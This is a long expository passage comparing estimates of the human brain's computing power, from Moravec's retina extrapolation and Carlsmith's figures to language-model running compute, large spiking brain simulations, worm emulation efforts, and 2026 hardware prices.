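In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs process images in a similar way. A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each axon carries information about a feature, such as an edge or a movement, in one patch of the image. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million edge or motion detections, repeated about ten times a second.

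Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. This is inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith later reached by counting.

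The result works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

One reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec had treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the microtubules inside them. Moravec replied that his calculation began with what the whole retina does, so it already covered every mechanism that contributes to the result. That is an advantage of the method, but only if he correctly described what the retina does.

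Carlsmith lists several things retinas do that Moravec's description left out: they anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, adjust to enormous changes in brightness and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. It is unclear how much the other functions would add to those figures.

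The ratio of 100,000 is uncertain too. Moravec later gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 4×10^12 instructions per second.

### What Deep Blue could confirm

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue had 256 chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, or about 1/30 of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the close match as support for the retina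 calculation.

The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain estimate had been a hundred times higher, the same match would have implied an efficiency of 1/3,000, which is no less plausible for a game that people did not evolve to play. Human efficiency at arithmetic is far lower still. Moravec rated a person at a millionth of a MIPS at most, which is one part in 10^14 of the brain's estimated power. Deep Blue also played differently from Kasparov. It searched a huge number of positions, looking ahead an average of fourteen half-moves, and its designers did not try to copy human strategy. At most, the result shows that a computer with less power than Moravec's estimate for the brain could match the best human at one intellectual task.

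Moravec found that his estimate of 100 million MIPS also agreed with an estimate of the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits his rule of one megabyte per MIPS. But there is no clear reason for brains to follow a rule drawn from computers, and Moravec gave examples of machines with far more or far less memory than the rule predicts.

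### Neurons or volume

In comments published with Moravec's essay, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg criticised extrapolating from the retina to the brain. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, and that it has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. He also thought that differences in tissue made volume the wrong basis for comparison. He preferred to compare the number of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina.

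Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his ratio implies that it is too large. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure. Moravec's published reply did not mention the mistake. Sandberg did reach a higher number by a separate method, which counts connections in the cortex instead of scaling up from the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, and assumed 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike. This gives 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

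Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons cost an animal about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computing done per unit of volume, however many cells that took. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. He accepted that the retina was not typical but was unsure which way this would bias the result. The retina may have evolved to do more computing per unit of volume than ordinary brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, and his estimate would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there.

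Synapse counts partly support Moravec. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina has about a billion synapses, which would mean that the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many. If most computing happens at synapses, as counting estimates usually assume, then comparing neurons understates the brain's computing power relative to the retina's. Energy use suggests a smaller ratio, since the brain uses only about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina. The choice of measure alone can change the result by a factor of about 1,000.

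### Networks that predict the retina's output

Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict when real ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power two of these networks would each need to model a whole retina.

The first, by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, predicts how ganglion cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Predicting one cell takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, but most of the computation is in the first layer, which all the cells can share. Carlsmith assumed that one network could cover 2,500 cells, which reduces the figure to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Modeling a million ganglion cells would then take 10^13 FLOP/s. This total depends heavily on the assumption. A typical experiment covers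 only 5 to 15 cells, and sharing the network among so few would raise the total to about 2×10^15 FLOP/s.

The second network, by Eleanor Batty and colleagues in 2017, predicts the firing of primate cells and captures about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It uses about 10^5 FLOPs for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells could share one network and allowed a separate network for each cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

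| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues' 10^13 | From Batty and colleagues' 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 times | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 times | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
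| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The last three columns give operations per second for the whole brain. The estimates based on the two networks range from 10^16 to 10^20, mostly above the range obtained by counting.

Even these estimates could be too low. The networks handle only black-and-white images no larger than 50 by 50 points, and researchers tested them on a narrow set of scenes. The networks don't adapt to changes in lighting, and they may miss patterns that involve several cells firing together. The retina also has fewer feedback connections than the cortex and probably changes less with experience.

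But there are better reasons to think the figures are too high. Predicting every spike is harder than providing the visual information an animal needs, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest network that could do it. The salamander network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s for a 50-by-50 image. A program that recognises objects in 224-by-224-pixel colour photographs needs about half as much to process ten photographs a second, and it must also detect edges and do much else that a retina doesn't. Carlsmith treats the retina networks as only weak evidence for a higher brain estimate, and this comparison supports him.

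### Hearing, speech and the cerebellum

Kurzweil's 2005 book used the same method on other parts of the brain. Lloyd Watts, who built computer models of the human auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the regions responsible at about 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. He also used a University of Texas simulation of a piece of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, which needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 as a cautious figure for his forecasts.

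The cerebellum is a doubtful starting point for estimating the whole brain's computing power. It has a large share of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and most of its neurons are small cells with few synapses. The computing power needed to imitate one of them may be a poor guide to the amount needed for a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses.

The hearing estimate depends heavily on the task chosen. Locating a sound and transcribing speech are both parts of hearing, but they lead to brain estimates a hundred times apart. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, applied the method to Deep Speech 2, a program that could transcribe spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people. It needed about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that people use more than 0.1% of the brain for this task, which puts the whole brain at about 10^12 FLOP/s or less.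 He also estimated 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain from a Google system that used 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second, assuming that people use 1% of the brain to translate. Carlsmith reports these estimates but did not check them.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, offer a somewhat better comparison, because there is evidence that their internal workings resemble those of the visual cortex. Units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues predicted the activity of cells in a later visual area of monkeys using a network trained only to categorise objects. The network accounted for about half of the variation that a model could explain. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues got a similar result for V1,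 where a network trained on photographs predicted the cells' activity slightly better than one trained directly on the recordings.

Carlsmith's estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The right answer is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, which is roughly what one careful human achieved. The classifier uses 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so he estimated that matching their speed would take 10^10 FLOP/s.

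He then had to guess what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work, and how much larger the program would have to be to classify images fully as well as people. In his middle case, the share is 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and the program has to be 100 times larger. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the task and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. More extreme guesses gave totals from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

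Carlsmith admits that he largely made these numbers up. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and can also recognise individual objects, such as a particular mug. Classifiers of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate when tested on pictures of household objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. Finding and outlining every object in a scene is also more work than naming one, and a leading program for doing so used about 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2.

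It's also unclear what the visual cortex is doing. A mouse's movements affect activity in its V1, and so does its sense of where it is in a maze. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the 307 monkey cells that Cadena's group recorded. Carlsmith compares his task to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. There may be no correct answer, however careful the measurement. He still takes some reassurance from the result, because to get much above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, he would have to suppose that matching just 1% of V1 takes about 1,000 times as much computing as the classifier uses. That makes it less likely that the counting range is far too low.

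### The running compute of a language model

Language models now do a much wider range of human work than any of these programs, and the compute needed to run some of them is easy to estimate. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers set during training. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by some value and adds the result to a total, which takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter.

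Many recent models use only a small part of themselves at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 552 billion main parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a table from a firm that tests AI systems, lists its speed as 163 tokens a second. The running compute is therefore

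2 × 16 billion × 163 ≈ 5×10^12 FLOP/s.

Other models whose developers publish parameter counts give similar results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters for the larger V4-Pro model, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports a speed of 78.1 tokens a second. The other two rows use figures from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Running compute, FLOP/s |
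|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | 74 | 9×10^11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 163 | 5×10^12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 31 | 6×10^12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 78.1 | 8×10^12 |

All four are below the counting range. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about 1/20 of Moravec's 10^14 and about 1/200 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough.

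The calculation leaves out the computation a model needs to look back over the text it has already seen. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 tokens of text to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The model also drafts several tokens ahead and checks them to write faster, and the drafts it rejects add computation. These additions are unlikely to change the power of ten by much. Memory is a bigger constraint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in models of this type, the computation depends on the active parameters, but the machine must hold all the parameters in memory.

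The comparison with a person is less clear because there is no agreed way to match a model's rate of reasoning to a person's rate of thought. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. At that rate DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need only 10^11 FLOP/s. But models also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. At its highest setting, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes about 74 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*.

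*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model can handle everyday programming and office work, and that it roughly matches the leading closed models on standard tests of such work. So computers can do a good deal of skilled human work with less computing power than nearly every estimate for the brain. Those estimates could still be right, since a particular task may need much less computing power than everything the brain does.

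For the same reason, the result doesn't show how much computing the remaining tasks would need. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific work that requires expert knowledge. Kimi K3 has more than six times as many active parameters, and its results are very uneven. It scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but 8.1% on a test of carrying out scientific research on a computer and 5.3% on a strict test of legal work. We can't infer how much computing a task needs from a model that fails at it, because closing the gap might take a model that uses more computing or just better training of a model that uses the same amount. These tests also leave out controlling a body, and the models' parameters stay fixed while they work, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes the computing needed for learning.

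To scale the language model's figure up to a whole brain, we would need to know what fraction of the brain people use for the same work. If it is 10%, the whole brain would need 5×10^13 FLOP/s, and if it is 1%, 5×10^14 FLOP/s. Both totals are reasonable estimates for the brain, but the percentages are guesses.

Scaling from such tasks may also give too low an estimate. Moravec argued that human abilities are strongest in what long mattered for survival, such as moving about, coordinating hand and eye, and dealing with other people. He considered them weak in arithmetic and only a little stronger in chess and proving theorems. Computers tend to match people first in tasks where the brain is least efficient. A large part of the brain may be doing work in those tasks that a computer can do with little computation, so the comparison makes the whole brain look easier to match than it is. Reading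 and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them, so they are a poorer guide than seeing or using one's hands.

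## What brain simulations on supercomputers have shown

The estimates so far have all been indirect. Neuroscientists can also build a model of brain tissue, run it on a large computer, and see how much hardware it takes and what the model does. At least two groups have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. These models don't think or act like a person, mainly for reasons that have little to do with computing power.

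### How a spiking simulation works

Many of the largest simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to a single point with a voltage. Current from the synapses raises or lowers the voltage, and charge leaks away so that the voltage drifts back to a resting level. The computer advances time in small steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds, and at each step replaces the voltage *V* with

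*V* + (*Δt* / *τ*) × (*E* − *V* + *R* × *I*).

Here *Δt* is the length of the step, *τ* sets how fast the charge leaks, *E* is the resting voltage, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane and *I* is the incoming current. If the new voltage is above a threshold, the neuron spikes and the program resets its voltage.

The program then delivers the spike to thousands of other neurons. It looks up a list of the neuron's synapses, which gives the target, weight and delay for each one. The delays differ because a spike takes longer to reach distant cells. Once the delay has passed, the program adds the weight to the target's incoming current. If the model includes learning, the program also keeps updating the stored weights.

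Simulating each neuron takes little arithmetic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond per neuron, or about 3×10^14 to 3×10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. Storing the list of synapses is more demanding, because 100 trillion synapses would fill 400 terabytes of memory even at four bytes each.

More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, short lengths of dendrite or axon, each with its own voltage and ion channels. A dendrite in such a model can produce its own spike, which a point neuron can't do.

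### Matching outputs and matching causes

Following Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

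Most of what people call brain simulation falls between the two. The equations for the neurons come from biology, but modellers have to guess many of the settings or tune them until the activity looks right. Realistic activity is weak evidence that the model has the right causes, because very different settings can produce much the same activity, as the simulations of the crab's stomach circuit showed. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of several species on ten features. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

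### The largest runs

In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the data on cell types and connections.

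Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that the full run took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. He thought this impressive because models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the simulated cortex was at rest. It had no detailed sensory input, its connections couldn't change, and it left out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

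Simulating neurons in this much detail takes a lot of computation. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CerebroSim* that the Fugaku run performed 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. If that speed corresponds to the 32-fold slowdown, simulating the mouse cortex in real time would take about 2×10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 2.6×10^10 for each neuron. That is around a million times the arithmetic needed for an integrate-and-fire neuron, and close to the amount needed for the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one neuron. A human brain at this level of detail would therefore again need about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. The top-ranked supercomputer, China's LineShine, reaches 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, according to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. However, nobody has shown that the brain's tasks require this much detail.

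Before a simulation can start, the computer has to create every neuron and synapse in memory, which can be slow. Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and several partners, mostly Italian, have worked on this problem. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to build the network directly in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU builds its own share without communicating with the others.

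They tested it on a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses on 32 GPUs. Building the network took 55.5 seconds instead of 686. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time, almost the same as before. Their largest actual run had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Its connections were random, so it tested the software and wasn't a model of any particular brain.

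The much larger figure from this work, 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on Jülich's new supercomputer JUPITER, is an extrapolation. Rules at the Italian computing centre prevented larger runs, so Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs each build only the share they would hold in a much bigger network. This test measures how much memory the network needs and how long it takes to build. It can't show how fast the full network would run, because no spikes travel during the test. The projected network has 87 times as many neurons as the largest one they ran.

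In September 2026, Feng and colleagues went beyond that size, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. They used 18,432 of the machine's nodes, the separate computers that make it up. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had simulated as many neurons, with about half as many synapses, on 14,012 GPUs.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
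| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | Point neurons, layered wiring within and between areas |
| Mouse cortex, Kuriyama and colleagues | About 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | Hundreds of compartments per neuron |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230.4 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Point neurons, random wiring |
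| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Simplified neurons, no separate record of each synapse |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Point neurons, fixed synapses |

The LineShine model's wiring came from brain scans. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second kind of scan, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, gave the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The program then drew the individual synapses at random, along with their weights and delays. The model therefore has about the right number of connections between regions, but its individual synapses don't match particular synapses in a real brain.

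The main stage of the computation took about 49 minutes. Feng and colleagues don't report how long a period of brain activity this covered, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown. As evidence of what the model does, they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, in healthy and epileptic versions. The healthy neurons fire steadily, while the epileptic ones fire in irregular clusters. The pattern is plausible, but they note that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scanner signals.

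### Memory and communication

In the LineShine run, the program performed 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s. The nodes it used have a theoretical peak of 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, so about 99% of their arithmetic capacity went unused. The Fugaku run used less than 2% of that machine's capacity.

The main cause is that processors spend much of their time moving data. When a spike arrives, the program has to fetch a few thousand entries scattered through memory, but does only one or two calculations with each. Spikes also have to travel between nodes in very small messages. The average message in the LineShine run was 357 bytes, while the network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues partly solved this by bundling spikes that were heading the same way. The brain's own delays helped, because a spike had an average of 76 time steps before it was due and the computer could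 send it while doing other work. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard methods, depending on the size of the run.

Memory capacity is the other limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU can supply, but 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven GPUs. From Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 to the American El Capitan, the speed of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold, while their memory rose only 540-fold.

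Feng and colleagues also saved memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. If the program created a synapse from random numbers, it can create the same synapse again from the same starting number whenever a spike needs it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But regeneration works only for synapses that never change. A model that learns has to store the changes to its synapses, so it can't save memory this way. Carlsmith's range includes learning, but none of the human-scale hardware figures here do.

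The computing power an emulation needs is also very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain, which leaves out only the most extreme case. They also made their own estimates for two kinds of model, neither of which could form lasting memories. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other gives each neuron five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They concluded that a worm or fly brain would fit on one GPU, a mouse brain on a small group of GPUs, and a human brain on a cluster about the size of the 100,000-GPU machine that the company xAI had built.

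Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith's count assumes, would cut the arithmetic by a factor of a hundred or more. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built to compute this way, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Most simulation software for ordinary GPUs doesn't yet work this way.

### Missing wiring and molecular data

Researchers use random wiring in these simulations because nobody has mapped the real wiring of a human brain. To map it, laboratories slice preserved tissue into sheets tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Imaging a complete mouse brain would take twenty of the fastest microscopes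 about four years, and images of a human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

A complete wiring diagram would still leave out most of the settings a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show where a synapse is but reveal little about which neurotransmitter it uses, which receptors the next cell has or which ion channels sit in its membrane. These determine how strong the connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so researchers may be able to work out some of these settings from shape.

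The alternative is to record the living brain and adjust the model until it behaves the same way. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike visible. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million cortical neurons, and they are too slow to catch individual spikes in many cells.

Researchers have mapped the wiring of all of the fruit fly brain's neurons, which number about 140,000. Models built on that map have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. The LineShine model has about 600,000 times as many neurons and has made no comparable prediction. The fly models cover only certain behaviours, but they show that a simulation based on a brain's real wiring can be more informative on a modest computer than a simulation without it on a huge one.

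### The worm *C. elegans*

The millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and an ordinary home computer can run a model of its whole nervous system. Biologists combined images from several animals to map its wiring, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, and published the diagram in 1986. Yet no model could reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, which suggests that hardware and a wiring diagram are not enough.

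OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, links models of the worm's neurons, muscles and body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow settings for the rest from other animals.

A 2024 model called BAAIWorm goes further, with 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles. What the body senses affects what the neurons do next, and the model moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. But Zhao and colleagues, who built it, could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings. They searched for synapse values that reproduced the worm's overall brain activity, but didn't require each synapse to have the effect its neurotransmitter would have. Some of the model's synapses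 may therefore work differently from the worm's, even though the overall activity matches.

Signals in the worm also often fail to follow the routes that its wiring diagram suggests. Randi and colleagues found this in 2023 by switching on individual neurons with light and watching which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals depart from the diagram because some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses, and no simulation of the worm includes these chemicals. Up to half of the synaptic connections in one worm may also be absent from another.

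Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without modelling any of the biology, and could predict that activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data.

This slow progress supports only limited conclusions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and worm laboratories have mostly collected data for other purposes. The worm is also unusual, because most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on chemical signals outside the synapses. A larger, better-organised effort might well succeed. But the work on the worm does show that surplus computing power doesn't make up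 for missing measurements.

### Copying without understanding

Even perfect data might not explain how a brain works. In their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the 6502 microprocessor and showed how those methods can mislead. In one test they disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time while it ran three video games, much as neuroscientists study what people lose after damage to part of the brain. Some transistors were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. These transistors were parts of general circuits, such as those for adding numbers, that *Donkey Kong* needed, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the test that they were specific to that game.

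This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write better software by extracting the brain's methods from recordings, but less so for emulation. Other engineers had built the simulated chip from photographs of the real one, and it ran the games correctly. They could copy the chip because they knew every connection and exactly how a transistor behaves. Brain modellers have neither a complete wiring map of a mammal's brain nor an exact account of how its cells behave. A brain also has thousands of kinds of cell that change as it learns, whereas a chip has a few kinds of simple, identical parts.

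A faithful emulation of a human brain would settle the first step of the hardware argument, because the machine running it would have enough computing power. The failure to produce one doesn't show that today's machines have too little, because the models so far lack the right connections and settings, which more computing power could not supply.

Developers also don't have to wait for a brain emulation to build AGI. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned to write programs from text and other training data, with no map of anyone's neurons. The LineShine simulation can't write a sentence, though it used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as that model needs to run. Developers who don't need to copy the brain can leave out any feature of it that doesn't help with the task and use whatever method suits the available chips, including the dense arithmetic that spiking models leave unused.

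## When hardware reached the estimates: forecasts against prices and machines

Moravec and Kurzweil each used the trend in computing power per dollar to project when $1,000 would buy as much as they estimated the brain has. Moravec's estimate was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He found that a given sum bought a million times as much computing in 1980 as in 1940. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to get there much sooner. The biggest machines of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he predicted that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough.

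He was less hopeful in 2009. He thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990, and he put a home computer at only about 10,000 MIPS. He expected closing the gap to take another 20 or 30 years, which means 2029 to 2039. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, quotes him on this (Grace, 2015).

Kurzweil gave a higher estimate and an earlier date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2×10^16 calculations per second by 2019. In a 2001 talk, *The Singularity*, he said it would take "about twenty years". In his 2005 book, he cut his estimate for the brain to 10^16, predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and dated the singularity to 2045, a date he kept in his 2024 book.

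### Prices and speeds in 2026

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second each time the numbers it works with halve in length. Scientific programs mostly use 64-bit numbers, while AI systems increasingly use 16, 8 or 4 bits. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice the ordinary "dense" speeds and apply only if half the numbers are zeros, arranged in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them.

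*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) lists the speeds of Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre chip. The B200 does 1.8×10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and 9×10^15 with 8-bit numbers, both sparse, but 4×10^13 with 64-bit numbers. Its 4-bit speed is above Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16, while its 64-bit speed is below Moravec's 10^14. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough for a synapse, so the dense 8-bit speed is a reasonable basis for comparison.

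The fastest consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 with 32 gigabytes of memory and a list price of $1,999, according to *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* (Zuhair, 2025). By September 2026, TechSpot put its average price at almost $5,000. Nvidia rates the card at about 1.05×10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.7×10^15 with 4-bit numbers without sparsity.

The best price data for data-centre chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the 2025 price of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at $26,000. Epoch's price-performance figures imply a price of roughly $35,000 for a chip of the B200's generation.

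The largest AI cluster is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100's dense 8-bit speed of about 2×10^15 operations a second. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then.

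The last four columns show how many "brains" each machine equals at four brain estimates.

| Machine | Price | Speed per second | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | About $5,000 | 1.05×10^14 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit dense | About $5,000 | 1.7×10^15 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| H100, 8-bit dense | $26,000 | 2×10^15 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
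| B200, 8-bit dense | About $35,000 | 4.5×10^15 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| LineShine, 64-bit | Not public | 2.2×10^18 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 220 | 22 |
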